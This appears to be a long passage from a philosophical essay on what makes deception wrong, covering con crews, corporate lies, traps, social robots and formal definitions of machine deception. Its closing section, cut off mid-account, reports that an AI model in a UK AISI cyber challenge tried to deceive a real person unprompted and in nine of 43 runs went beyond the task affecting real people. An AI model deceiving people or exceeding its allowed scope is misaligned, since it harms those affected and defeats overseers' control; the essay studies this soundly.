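This presumption is much weaker than trust in the speaker's honesty. Trofim understands Pavel perfectly but doesn't trust him at all. When Pavel says "Pinsk" hoping that Trofim will think "Minsk", he betrays no trust, because Trofim would have learned the truth by trusting him. But if the bluff works, Pavel deceives Trofim and may gain something from him.

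The laws of war draw a similar line. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions on international conflicts allows ruses such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation. It forbids soldiers to kill, injure or capture enemies by perfidy, which means inviting their confidence in the protections of international law while intending to betray it. A general may leave campfires burning so that the enemy thinks his army hasn't moved, but his soldiers may not raise a white flag and then open fire. Both tricks use the enemy's decisions, but only the false surrender abuses trust. This is some evidence that people treat the abuse of trust as a separate wrong, though it isn't decisive, because the rule also helps keep soldiers willing to accept real surrenders.

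An account based on trust can't explain what is wrong with tricks like the imitation boiler, so it doesn't cover all deception, but it can still be part of the explanation. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan describes two approaches to manipulation, one based on violating autonomy and the other on violating trust, and thinks they support each other.

### The desire not to be wrong

A man on a train told the stranger beside him that he had once been a concert pianist, and the stranger did nothing as a result. Fehige and Wessels (2019), in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, offer an explanation that covers cases like this. It needs four premises:

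- People usually want not to have false beliefs, and they want this for its own sake as well as for its usefulness.
- Getting what one wants for its own sake is at least part of one's welfare, so the frustration of such a desire is a harm.
- Having a false belief frustrates the desire not to have it.
- There is a duty not to harm people.

Causing a false belief is then wrong unless something outweighs the harm. Fehige and Wessels think that all of morality comes down to the fulfilment of desires, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

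False beliefs often cause harm, as when someone wrongly thinks the shops are open and wastes a journey. Fehige and Wessels argue that a false belief can also be part of a harm, even if it has no effects and the believer never discovers it. They compare this with a friend's promise to a dying woman, Mary, that her novel will be published after her death. If the friend breaks the promise, Mary will never know, but she wanted the novel to be published, not just to believe that it would be. The stranger on the train presumably wanted to be right about the people he met, even if he never thought about it, and he is now wrong about one of them.

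Someone could object that this argument makes childlessness a harm to anyone who wants children, and Fehige and Wessels accept that it does. They also accept that the argument doesn't protect people who don't care whether a belief of theirs is true. In their view, respecting truth regardless of what anyone wants would turn truth into an idol.

Fehige and Wessels sketch an argument that everyone with a false belief must want not to have it. Suppose that believing there is a frog in front of you means having a mental picture that tends to appear only when there is one. Someone who pictures a frog that isn't there still has a tendency not to picture absent frogs. If a tendency to do something counts as a desire to do it, she wants not to have her false belief. Fehige and Wessels suspect that a step in this argument fails. Equating tendencies with desires looks like the weakest step, since people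 tend to catch colds in winter without wanting to.

The explanation accounts less well for the complaint of having been used. Steffi's honest mistake about the date of a talk frustrated Paul's desire for the truth as much as a lie would have. Fehige and Wessels deliberately ask what is wrong with causing false beliefs by any method. They also doubt that a deceiver's state of mind matters in itself. In an example from Shiffrin, Bette hides her breast cancer from close friends. In one version she considers whether this is justified, and in the other she gives it no thought, but her reasons for hiding it are equally good and the effects are the same in both. As Fehige and Wessels read Shiffrin, only the thoughtless deception is wrong. They can't see why Bette should owe her friends care that would make no difference to them.

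Yet the pensioner would resent the fraudulent caller more than a bank clerk who had cost her the same amount by an honest mistake. Fehige and Wessels could answer that people have other desires about how others treat them. They mention that some ways of causing false beliefs may frustrate a person's desire to have the deceiver as a friend. The pensioner may well want not to be someone's tool, and if so, the caller has frustrated that desire too. This answer makes her complaint depend on that desire, whereas a Kantian would say she had a complaint whether or not she minded.

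### Deceiving people to gain power over them

Fehige and Wessels remark that other people may see what we want more clearly than we do, and that large parts of the economy make a business of deceiving people about their own desires. *Machine Learning Manipulation as Treachery*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, discusses a related business, that of data companies such as Facebook. These companies analyse users' personal data with machine learning, in which software finds patterns in examples. The patterns can reveal when a particular person is most vulnerable to influence. The article examines how the companies obtained this knowledge, whereas critics have mostly discussed what they do with it.

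According to the article, the companies led users to believe that recommendation systems existed to personalise their experience, when the main purpose was to discover their vulnerabilities. Suppose a woman chooses videos late at night, thinking she is teaching the system her tastes. Her choices also show the company that she is lonely and can't sleep. The company needs her to choose freely, because choices it made for her would reveal nothing about her.

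The article calls this treachery, meaning that the deceiver sets out to gain power over people by using their own agency. Treachery is wrong even if the deceiver never uses the power, although other considerations might outweigh the wrong. The article rejects several other explanations of why the companies acted wrongly, including that they hid their commercial aims, failed to obtain informed consent, or dominated their users. A company could be open about wanting to make money and still mislead people about what their clicks were for. Domination doesn't require deception, since a person can have power over someone who knows exactly how that power was gained.

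Suppose a lodger offers to help his elderly landlord with his letters and bills. His real aim is to learn what times of day the landlord is confused enough to sign anything. He keeps notes for a few months, then finds a job in another city and leaves without asking for a signature. The landlord has lost no money and got some useful help. But if he found the notes, he would have good reason to feel wronged.

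The landlord would still have a complaint if he found the notes years later, when the lodger was dead, so the lodger's wrong was not only that he put the landlord at risk. The lie about his motives doesn't seem to account for the whole complaint either. Another lodger might tell a similar lie so that he could secretly arrange for repairs to the roof. Both lie, and neither takes anything, but what the first one did seems worse. A sceptic could say that the first lodger simply had worse intentions. A defender of the treachery explanation can accept this and add that the intention was directed at the landlord, who helped to carry it out each time he answered a question.

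The case against the companies depends on a factual claim about their main purpose. Recommendation systems personalise what people see, and a company might learn about its users' weaknesses as a by-product, which would not be treachery on the article's definition. The definition also seems to leave out a company that never set out to discover vulnerabilities but kept its system because the discoveries helped it sell advertisements. An account based on function, like the one that counted the market trader as a deceiver, could include that company.

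In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) argue that objections to automated influence based on privacy, exploitation and manipulation are each more convincing as criticisms of social structures than of particular interactions between a company and a user. A company can learn very little from one woman's choice of videos, for example, without data from millions of other people to compare it with. If the companies had told everyone the truth and most people had carried on clicking, nobody would have been a victim of treachery, but the companies would have almost as much power. So treachery can explain how the companies wronged the people they misled, but it leaves out much of what worries people about their power.

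### Deceiving people for their own good

Korsgaard, in *What's Wrong With Lying?*, treats lies told for the listener's own good as the best test of what is wrong with lying itself, because they serve no bad purpose that could make them wrong for another reason. A doctor who gives a patient sugar pills to help him sleep, for example, doesn't want power over the patient.

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, have difficulty explaining why there should be any presumption against lying to people to help them. They usually say that people are the best judges of their own good, so those who lie to help others tend to misjudge it. Korsgaard replies that if what is good for people is a matter of fact, some people will know more about it than others, and there is little reason to expect everyone to be the expert on their own life. A consequentialist might then say that it is less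 bad for people to make their own mistakes. But if only results count, it doesn't matter who makes a mistake when the damage is the same. On the Kantian view, people have a right to decide what counts as good in their own lives because the lives are theirs.

Fehige and Wessels can avoid the question of expertise, because on their account a false belief is itself part of a harm. However, the patient may care much more about sleeping than about knowing what is in the pills. The harm of being wrong about them would then be small compared with the benefit, and the doctor would have done the right thing. The patient could still say, "You should have asked me." Korsgaard's account explains this complaint, because the doctor decided for him whether better sleep was worth being deceived.

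The patient might also feel betrayed, even though the pills worked. Hinchman, in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, observes that people can betray someone's trust while doing what they were trusted to do, for example if they do it only because somebody forces them. The doctor did help the patient sleep, as the patient trusted him to, but the patient also trusted what the doctor told him about the pills.

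The surprise party is a harder case for a Kantian. The wife couldn't agree to a quiet dinner that was never going to happen, yet hardly anyone thinks her husband wronged her. A Kantian could say that she has in effect agreed to this kind of deception, particularly if she once planned such a party for him. This answer is less convincing if she has always said she hates surprises, but then the husband's deception also seems less innocent.

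In *Consent and deception*, Jubb (2017) criticises the philosopher Tom Dougherty's view that consent is invalid whenever the person was deceived about something that would have changed their mind. Dougherty was writing about sex, but Jubb points out that the view would apply to consent of any kind, and that deception is important in smoothing social relations. He agrees that some sexual deceptions are seriously wrong, but thinks we can explain why without saying that they invalidate consent.

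Suppose a man invites his lonely neighbour to dinner by falsely telling her that a guest has cancelled and the food will go to waste. She comes, but she would have been too proud to accept if she had known that he had cooked for her. All five conditions for making use of her agency hold, but it would be absurd to say that she came to dinner without consenting. A Kantian can admit this and still think that she has a small complaint. How serious the complaint is depends on how much the decision mattered to her, and most people care more about what medicine they take than about why someone invited them to dinner.

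The table compares the four explanations on a few cases. "Yes" means that the explanation finds something wrong, though other considerations may outweigh it.

| Case | No chance to agree | Abuse of trust | Desire not to be wrong | Treachery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief's accomplice imitates a boiler so that a guard keeps walking | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A doctor tells a patient that sugar pills are a sedative | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
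| A lodger pretends to help his landlord in order to learn his weak moments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A man falsely tells a stranger that he was a concert pianist | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
| A bank clerk's honest mistake leads a customer to move her savings | No | No | Yes | No |

The Kantian argument fits the exploitation account best. It concerns people whose contribution the deceiver needs, so it explains the guard's complaint without supposing that he trusted the thief, and it doesn't imply that the clerk is a deceiver. It is unclear whether the argument applies to the supposed pianist, because he needed nothing from the stranger, and the exploitation account doesn't cover him for the same reason. The Kantian argument also implies that there is something wrong with using people whether or not the deceiver gains unfairly. This suits the exploitation account, which has to include the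 novice builder and the patient with the sugar pills.

It doesn't explain the further complaint about trust that the guard would have against a thief who had first befriended him.

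## Deception carried out by groups and through designed objects

Several people can share the work of a deception, just as two diners can share the task of passing the salt. The warehouse thief, for example, needed an accomplice to imitate the boiler. Deceivers can also use an object, such as a trap or a robot, to do part of the work.

### A confidence crew

In *The Big Con*, the linguist David Maurer (1940) draws on conversations with American swindlers to describe the fight store, a fraud that crews ran in the early twentieth century. A "roper" looked for a man with money, known as the mark. The roper claimed to be secretary to a millionaire who travelled with his own prize fighter and bet heavily on him. He said he was sick of his employer and had arranged for the fighter to go down in the tenth round. He couldn't bet against his employer himself, so he needed a partner to place the bet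 and share the winnings.

In the sixth round, the millionaire's fighter hit his opponent over the heart. The opponent fell with blood coming from his mouth, and a doctor pronounced him dead. The mark lost his bet and hurried out of town with everyone else, afraid that the police would arrest him over the death.

Buck Boatwright, who ran fight stores in Missouri and Kansas around 1900, kept the stakes in a safe with a second door at the back. An assistant in the next room took the money out so other crew members could bet it again. *On Cooling the Mark Out* (Goffman, 1952) describes another role in confidence games, the cooler, who stays behind to calm the mark.

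| Role | Job | Does this person tell the mark anything false? |
|---|---|---|
| Roper | Finds the mark and wins his confidence | Yes, about who he is and how the fight will end |
| Insideman | Plays the millionaire and takes the bets | Yes, about who he is |
| Shills | Bet the crew's own money so that the mark will bet more | No |
| Fighters | Box convincingly and stage the death | No |
| Doctor | Examines the fallen man | Yes, about the death |
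| Assistant | Empties the safe from behind | No, the mark never sees him |
| Fixer | Bribes the police | No, he deals only with officials |
| Cooler | Talks the mark into accepting his loss | Not necessarily |

Several of these people lie, but a crew can deceive someone without lying. Ben Marks, who ran card games in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in the 1860s, threw three cards face down and invited people to find the queen. A shill bet a dollar and found it. Another accomplice started talking to a bystander who looked rich, and the two of them secretly bent a corner of the queen to mark it. Once the bystander had bet a large sum, Marks straightened that corner and bent the corner of a different card. The shill had really won, and the bent card had been the queen when they bent it, so the bystander concluded for himself that it still was.

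Michael Bratman's account of shared intention can explain this kind of group deception. Marks and his accomplices each intended that they cheat the bystander together, through compatible plans. The fight store added a second, false partnership. The victim thought that he and the roper shared a plan to cheat the millionaire, and the crew's real plan depended on the victim doing his part in that supposed plan.

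The mark did a lot of the work in the larger frauds that Maurer calls big-con games. The crew let him win some money and then sent him home for more. He emptied his bank account, sold property or borrowed from friends, none of which the crew could have done for him. In the fight store, the crew then used his judgement again to get rid of him, because a man who thinks he is an accessory to manslaughter has good reason to leave quickly and say nothing.

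Maurer thought that confidence games succeed only because the mark is dishonest, and cited the saying that you can't cheat an honest man. This fits the fight store, but the pensioner who moved her savings wasn't trying to cheat anyone. Maurer also got his information from confidence men, who had a motive for thinking this way. Goffman observes that they avoid remorse by telling themselves that the mark is a fool who wanted illegal gains and wasn't clever enough to get them.

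Goffman argues that the mark, the victim of a con, loses his view of himself as shrewd along with his money. He committed himself to that view by joining the scheme, and the loss proves him wrong. The cooler, a member of the con crew, offers him another way to see himself so that he can go home without complaining. Goffman says that people in honest organisations do the same job, for example in the complaints department of a large shop. A company needs this work done more than a con crew does, because it can't leave town to avoid complaints.

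### When a company makes a false statement

Companies speak through people. Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, explains this as proxy agency, in which one person's act can count as the act of another person or a group. If you give a friend power of attorney to sell your house, you sell the house when she signs the papers. Her signature has this effect because the people involved in the sale accept that it does. A spokesperson's words count as the company's for the same reason. The company must have authorised her to speak for it, and the audience must know this and understand what spokespeople do.

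A shill also acts for a group, but the mark must not know this. Proxy agency is therefore a better explanation of how a company can make a false statement than of how a crew of swindlers can deceive someone.

Lying seems to require beliefs. Hyska (2023) points out in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* that anyone who thinks groups can lie has to accept that groups can believe things. On one view, a group's beliefs are the sum of its members' beliefs. On another, a group can believe something that none of its members believes. An article from Oxford University Press gives the example of a philosophy department whose members agree, after hours of discussion, that Jane Smith is the best remaining applicant, although none of them thinks so.

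The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that if a group could believe something just by agreeing to accept it, groups could too easily escape the charge of lying. The directors of a tobacco company, for example, could vote to accept that smoking is safe and then announce it without lying. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Epistemology of Groups*, Lackey holds that a group believes something when a significant proportion of the members who matter to its decisions believe it, and their combined reasons don't seriously conflict. But she also holds that a group can lie even when no member does, because a group lies if it states something it believes is false, intending to deceive.

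Suppose a firm makes electric blankets, and 3 of the 200 it tested this year overheated. Tom, in the press office, knows only about last year's tests, which went well. He drafts a statement that the firm's blankets have passed every safety test. All five directors have read the new results but approve the statement because they want to keep selling blankets. Ravi, who hasn't seen the results, reads it out to reporters. In Goffman's terms for speakers, Ravi is the animator, Tom is the author and the firm is the principal.

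Tom and Ravi believe the statement, so neither is lying. The directors know it is false but haven't said anything to the public. On Lackey's account, the firm has lied. The firm is committed to what Ravi said, so even if all five directors retire next month, customers can still expect it to withdraw the statement and replace their blankets. A sceptic could reply that the directors are the liars and Ravi is their innocent agent, like the waiter who handed over the wrong coat. That fairly describes who behaved badly, but it leaves out the firm's commitment.

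Now suppose that only a test engineer knows about the overheating, and she never sees the statement. On Lackey's account the firm doesn't lie, because hardly anyone who runs it believes the statement is false. It may just have been careless. But perhaps the press office habitually doesn't ask the engineers for new results, and the habit has lasted because confident statements sell blankets. Then, like the market trader who never noticed that his pause misled customers, the firm deceives people on the functional definition, even though nobody there has lied or meant to mislead anyone.

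Companies can also mislead people with true statements. In *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, Marsili imagines a firm called Nicotella, whose new e-cigarette has a battery that can explode. The board hides the evidence and tells its marketing department to say only that the smoke is safe, which is true, and customers conclude that the e-cigarette is safe. Marsili argues that Lackey's definition would wrongly call this a lie, because it counts whatever a group intends to convey as an assertion. He proposes that a group asserts only what it explicitly presents as true. The group must also commit itself to the claim, which means being ready to give reasons if challenged and accepting the consequences if the claim is false.

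Marsili also thinks that a group can lie without trying to deceive anyone. Between 2008 and 2015, Volkswagen developed a device to cheat emissions tests. In Marsili's fictional version of the scandal, everyone has seen proof that the directors ordered the device, but a legal loophole protects them as long as the company denies it. The company issues the denial, and nobody believes it. Marsili calls this a lie because the company has committed itself to something it knows is false.

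The account of deception as exploitation applies to Nicotella but not to the imaginary Volkswagen. Nicotella's customers bought e-cigarettes for reasons the board had arranged, and they might have refused if they had known about the batteries. The imaginary Volkswagen got what it wanted from the law without anyone believing its denial.

### Sharing blame for a statement

A firm and its spokesperson can both be at fault. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, separates the question of whom to blame from that of who should compensate the victims. Both the person who authorises an act and the person who performs it are normally open to blame, because each contributed to it intentionally. Ignorance can excuse either person if it wasn't their own fault. Compensation depends on whether the spokesperson stayed within the authority the firm gave them.

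Ravi therefore has a good excuse, and the firm owes compensation to anyone whose blanket caught fire. If Ravi had departed from his instructions and added that the blankets could safely be used in the bath, that claim would be his own and he would be liable for its results. The firm might also be liable if it had failed to supervise him.

Garcia-Godinez denies that anyone can authorise a crime. He says that a mafia boss who orders a killing delegates the task, and the killer does not act as his proxy. The same should be true of a shill. But this restriction could help dishonest companies. If the statement about the blankets is criminal fraud, the firm could argue that its directors had no power to authorise it, so the statement was never the firm's. One reply is that the directors were entitled to authorise Ravi to speak about safety, did so, and misused this power by having him say something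 false. This seems right, but it means that a lawful power can make an unlawful statement the firm's own. That makes it less clear why a boss's order can't make a crime his own in the same way.

### Traps

A trap can work after the hunter who set it has gone home. In his essay "Vogel's Net" (1996), the anthropologist Alfred Gell discussed a New York exhibition in which the curator Susan Vogel displayed a rolled-up hunting net, made by the Zande people of central Africa, as if it were a work of art. The philosopher Arthur Danto had argued that the net was only a tool. Gell replied that traps can express ideas as complex as those in many artworks, because someone who looks at a trap can work out the hunter's plan and the animal's way of life.

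One of his examples is a trap that shoots an arrow when an animal touches a cord. The cord takes the place of the hunter's senses, the trigger responds to it, and the bent bow supplies the force in place of his arm. The trap also has to suit its victim, so the hunter needs to know where the animal walks and how high off the ground its body is. A rat trap can offer a dark, narrow opening of the kind rats like to explore, so a habit that usually helps a rat find food or shelter leads it to its death.

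In Enfield's terms, the hunter does the composing and anticipating in advance and leaves the final control to the animal's movements. This makes a trap less flexible than an accomplice such as a shill, who can stop betting if a policeman walks in. An arrow trap will shoot even a child who wanders down the path.

Whether a trap deceives depends on which definition we use. The traditional definition requires intent, which a trap can't have, so only the hunter can be the deceiver. On Artiga and Paternotte's functional definition, an object can be deceptive because of what it is for, and the leaves over a pit are there to make it look like solid ground. Artiga and Paternotte didn't write their definition for such objects, but they accept that people can give objects functions, so it extends easily to the leaves.

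However, the pit isn't a deceiver, just as a forged banknote isn't a forger. It has no intentions toward the animal and can't give reasons for trapping it. Some traps aren't deceptive at all. A fishing net, for example, can work just by being too wide for the fish to swim around.

An animal doesn't act for reasons, so a hunter who traps one is in the same position as the biologist who lured fireflies with a torch. But a trap for people can meet all five conditions for making use of someone's agency. Suppose a thief fits a cash machine with a false front that copies cards and records PINs. A customer uses the machine because she needs cash. She would walk away if she knew about the false front, and the PIN she types lets the thief empty her account.

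A thief who fits a false front to a cash machine may be asleep when a customer types in her PIN the next morning. On Davidson's view of action, the thief performed a single action, fitting the false front, and we can describe it as deceiving her because of what happened the next morning. On the distributed view, the deception is still going on while she types, and the machine is doing a part of it that an accomplice might have done by looking over her shoulder. On both views, only the thief can be held responsible for the deception.

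### Robots designed to seem social

Gell's arrow trap is a simple automaton, and his question about what an object contributes also arises for social robots, machines designed to interact with people. Such a robot may have eyes it doesn't see with. Designers include them because people respond to eye contact and tend to trust a machine more when it has human features.

Sætra (2021) argues in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* that a robot can't deceive anyone and can only be a tool people use to deceive. He compares it to a costume that its designer wears at a masquerade. The person responsible may be the one who made the robot, sold it or put it to use. It can be hard to tell who that is when the machine is complicated, but Sætra doesn't accept unpredictability as an excuse, because somebody chose to build a machine they couldn't predict.

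Sætra defines deception by its effect on the person deceived, so designers can deceive people without intending to. His main concern is that people who find out a robot has deceived them may become less willing to cooperate, and that a society with many such robots may come to trust less in general. He cites research in which robots got more cooperation from human opponents in a game when they hid that they were robots. If so, each maker gains by drawing on the trust people have in one another, while everyone is worse off if that trust declines, as with the fake calls for help. Whether robots have this effect is an empirical question, which he can't settle by argument.

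Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, divides robotic deception into three types:

- **External state deception** is about the world outside the robot. For example, a medical robot might give a patient a misleading picture of their health to tempt them into unnecessary treatment.
- **Superficial state deception** makes a robot seem to have an ability or feeling that it lacks.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals something that the robot can do. For example, it might turn its eyes away from someone who is undressing while a hidden camera goes on recording.

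Critics such as the sociologist Sherry Turkle object most to robots that pretend to have feelings. Danaher thinks this usually isn't deception at all. His partner can judge his love only by how he behaves, and he argues that we should judge robots by the same evidence. A pair of painted eyes shouldn't convince anyone that a robot can see, but it might be convincing if the robot followed people round the room and could describe their clothes. If a robot always behaves as a friend would, Danaher sees no good reason to call its friendship fake. He considers hidden state deception much more serious and calls it a form of betrayal.

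With a robot, though, we can often find out why it behaves as it does. Suppose a widower has a companion robot that tells him it gets lonely when he goes out. He stays in more and keeps paying the monthly subscription because he can't bear to abandon the robot. Then he learns that it sounds lonely only in the week before each payment. Danaher could say that its behaviour was inconsistent, since real loneliness wouldn't depend on the date of a bill. But the company might make the robot sound lonely all the time because it has found that this stops customers from cancelling. The robot's behaviour would then be consistent, but the widower would still have grounds to complain.

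Danaher explains this complaint better, using Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Roxane falls in love with Christian because of letters that Cyrano has written for him. Danaher suggests asking whose motives a robot's signals really serve. He allows that an advanced robot might have deceptive goals of its own, but the widower's robot serves the company.

On the exploitation account, whether the company used the widower by deceiving him depends on whether he would have kept paying if he had known why it made the robot sound lonely. If he would have, because he enjoys spending time with the robot and doesn't mind the sales technique, then the company hasn't used him in this way. This test doesn't depend on whether the robot has feelings.

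### Makers, sellers and users

In 1993, the designer Bruce Tognazzini compared software design to stage magic, in which the audience sees a different act from the one the magician performs. He thought that designers, like magicians, should be honest about creating an illusion. In *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, Coeckelbergh (2017) goes further and suggests dropping the contrast between illusion and reality. He sees designers and users as creating a performance together, and thinks we should ask whether it is good for the people involved.

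Coeckelbergh concludes that users share responsibility for the performance. Neither they nor the designers fully control it, so each has limited responsibility. For example, people have become attached to robot vacuum cleaners, although the designers never meant them to. He thinks machines also take part in the performance but can't be responsible for it, because when somebody asks them to answer for what happened, they can only react.

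An adult who chats to a toy robot, knowing what it is, is doing what Goffman called keying, like an actor in a stage fight. But other people don't know they are in a performance. Maurer described swindlers' fake betting clubs and brokers' offices as theatres in which the mark unknowingly played a part. The mark was responsible for trying to cheat a millionaire, but taking part in the show didn't make him responsible for being deceived by it.

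Coeckelbergh can object to a performance that harms people, and he doubts whether robots should act as carers for elderly people with limited mental abilities. He also recognises that some people have more power than others to decide what the performance will be. However, two users can interact with the same robot in the same way even though only one of them knows it is a machine. It is hard to explain why this difference matters without saying that the other user has been deceived.

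Suppose a company makes a robot dog that whimpers when its owner leaves the room. A shop advertises it as a pet that will love you. A woman buys one for her father, whose memory is failing, and tells him it is a puppy. He stops going to his weekly lunch club because he doesn't want to leave it alone.

The daughter told the lie, so she is most to blame if she could see what it was doing to her father. The shop's slogan would mislead few healthy adults, but the shop is more to blame if it aims the slogan at people with dementia. The makers may have had children's games in mind when they designed the dog. But if they learn that many buyers use it as the daughter did, and they keep the whimper because those buyers pay well, the whimper has acquired a new function and the makers can no longer say the deception is only hers. Her father helps keep the performance going whenever he comforts the dog,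 but he isn't responsible for the deception.

Sætra's view that some human is always responsible fits this case, but it doesn't say how to divide the responsibility among the three. Garcia-Godinez points out that an owner may have to pay for damage that a real dog does, but the dog isn't the owner's proxy, because nobody can authorise a dog to do anything. Nobody can authorise the robot dog either, so its makers can't disown what it does by showing that it exceeded its authority, as the blanket firm could with what Ravi said about the bath.

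## Machines as deceivers and as the deceived

The robot dog whimpers because its makers built it to. Castelfranchi, in *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other*, predicted in 2000 that software agents would go further and deceive people, and one another, on purpose. He expected some of them to work for fraudsters, but thought others would have respectable reasons:

- A database could give an unauthorised user a cover story to protect confidential information.
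- A bidding agent could hide how much its owner was willing to pay.
- A personal assistant could mislead its owner for the owner's own good, as a doctor might play down a drug's side effects.

In all three examples, somebody wants the software to deceive. Under the exploitation account, we can treat the software like the false front on a cash machine and call the person who set up the software the deceiver. The account is harder to apply when software misleads someone and nobody wanted it to.

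The five conditions for making use of someone's agency require the deceiver to want a result. A machine can therefore meet them only if it can want things, or do something close enough to wanting.

### Belief and intention as patterns of behaviour

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) starts from the traditional definition of deception, which depends on what the deceiver believes and intends. It defines belief and intention by behaviour, which lets us say that a machine believes or intends something without claiming that it has a mind.

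A structural causal game is a diagram of a game in which arrows show what each event depends on and what each player can see. Researchers can add an arrow, so that a player sees something that was hidden, and work out what the player would then do. Ward and colleagues use this to give three definitions:

- A player believes a statement if they act as though they know it is true, and would have acted differently had they known it was false.
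- A player intends to influence something if that was the reason for their choice, so they would have chosen differently if the effect had already been achieved.
- A signaller deceives a target about a statement if the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes the statement although it is false, and the signaller doesn't believe it.

In their main example, the signaller is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends a position or retreats, and the target sees which and decides whether to attack. A strong signaller prefers to defend and a weak one prefers to retreat, but both types care more about avoiding an attack. The target wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. In each cell below, the first number is the signaller's payoff and the second is the target's.

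| Signaller | Target attacks | Target holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Strong, retreats | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Weak, defends | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Weak, retreats | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

Suppose signallers always defend, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. Neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating. A target that holds back when it sees a signaller defend is right nine times in ten.

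Now suppose the signaller is weak. The target holds back, just as it would if it knew that the signaller was strong, but it would attack if it knew that the signaller was weak. By the behavioural test, it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The weak signaller defends only to prevent an attack. If the target were certain to hold back, the signaller would retreat and get 3 instead of 2. Since signallers defend whether they are strong or weak, this one doesn't count as believing that it is strong. The case therefore meets all three parts of the definition of deception.

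The example also fits the five conditions. The signaller needs the target to hold back, makes itself look like a strong player, and gains when the target makes a choice it would not have made had it known the truth. Two computer programs could play this game, just as two generals could.

The definition excludes accidents and honest mistakes. If one submarine correctly reports the position of a minefield to another but noise garbles the message, the second may steer into the mines. The sender wanted to influence its course, but not toward the mines. A tennis umpire who misjudges a ball misleads the player without deceiving him, because the umpire believes the call. The definition also excludes the man who told a stranger on a train that he had been a concert pianist, because he was not trying to get the stranger to decide anything.

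The test for belief is cruder than the everyday notion. A target who knows that one signaller in ten is weak can still count as believing that this one is strong. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that treating belief as all or nothing may be less precise than measuring it by degrees. Skyrms judged signals by how they change probabilities, so he would not say that the weak signaller misinforms anyone. Every signaller defends, so seeing one defend leaves the probability that it is strong at 90%.

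Under this test, an honest mistake can also count as deception. Suppose an estate agent tells a buyer that a roof is sound. He believes it, but he would have said the same if he had known that the roof leaked, and it does leak. Judged by what he tells buyers, he doesn't believe the roof is sound, because his words don't depend on whether it is. So he has deceived the buyer under this definition, although he said what he thought. That seems harsh on the estate agent, but it makes sense to ask the same question about a machine, because a program's statements about the world may have little to do with what it does.

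### Definitions that leave out the deceiver's mind

A regulator may be unable to find out what a machine intends, even in this behavioural sense. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney defines deception and manipulation without mentioning intention. A statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse. He thinks AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people usually apply to one another.

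Suppose a chatbot with outdated information tells a traveller that a museum opens on Mondays. The traveller wouldn't have believed this if they had known the current opening hours, so the statement is presumably deceptive on Tarsney's definition. Ward and colleagues would compare the chatbot to the umpire. It would be too strict to call a person a deceiver for such a mistake. But customers can reasonably expect a company to correct its chatbot's errors without requiring proof that anyone or anything meant to mislead them.

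Tarsney also proposes "extreme transparency" requirements for AI-generated content, and defensive systems that add context to AI-written text. For example, a note under the chatbot's answer might give the museum's current opening hours. He argues that such systems can offer some protection against powerful AI agents without being agents themselves.

Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* approaches manipulation from the victim's side. In the film *Ex Machina*, a humanlike robot called Ava pretends to love a programmer, Caleb, so that he will help it escape, and then leaves him to die. Klenk argues that people like Caleb can be victims of manipulation whether or not the thing that influenced them has agency. On his account, behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way.

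He imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago is a cyborg. Othello would form the same false belief in the same way, so whatever is wrong with his state of mind would be the same. If Iago had been honest and Othello had suspected Desdemona because of a bad dream, the result would have been tragic, but Othello would not have been manipulated. And if Desdemona had been unfaithful, Othello could still complain about how he came to believe it.

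Klenk accepts that only some kinds of explanation of behaviour count, and his account depends heavily on which ones. For example, a cleaner whose employer steals her wages may walk home because she can't afford the bus. The injustice explains her walk, but nobody has manipulated her into walking. One could require the injustice to affect how the situation looks to the victim, which would bring Klenk's account closer to the five conditions.

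It is also unclear how a machine can commit an injustice if it has no duties. Klenk thinks technology can enable injustice without having intentions, and his account of manipulators suggests one way this might happen. He says manipulators are negligent because they choose a means of influence that works, without caring whether it shows people good reasons. That describes a system that recommends whichever videos keep people watching, even though the system can't care about anything. A viewer could therefore have a complaint before anyone settles whether the system has intentions, but would still need to know whom to complain to.

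### Who benefits from calling a model an agent?

Timaite and Castelle worry that people will complain to, or about, the wrong party. They hold that people ascribe agency to one another, so they reject the idea that an AI model has a measurable amount of it and call claims about models' "increasing agency" nonsensical. They prefer to ask, as the sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues do, when people start to treat AI systems as agents. In one study by Anicker and a co-author, some people who talked to a chatbot came to see it as an agent and others didn't.

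Companies have a reason to encourage people to see their products as agents. In 2024, Google introduced Gemini 2.0 as a model for the "agentic era", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described AI agents as virtual employees joining the workforce. Timaite and Castelle argue that if people accept this description, they may blame the model for a harm and overlook the company that made it.

Calling a model a deceiver doesn't have to excuse its maker, just as Othello's guilt doesn't reduce Iago's. But a model can't pay compensation or go to prison, so if people blame only the model, nobody has to repair the harm.

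### A deception nobody had asked for

In July 2026, an AI model tried to deceive a real person although nobody had told it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge that involved retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general release models. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the challenge in ways that affected real people and organisations.

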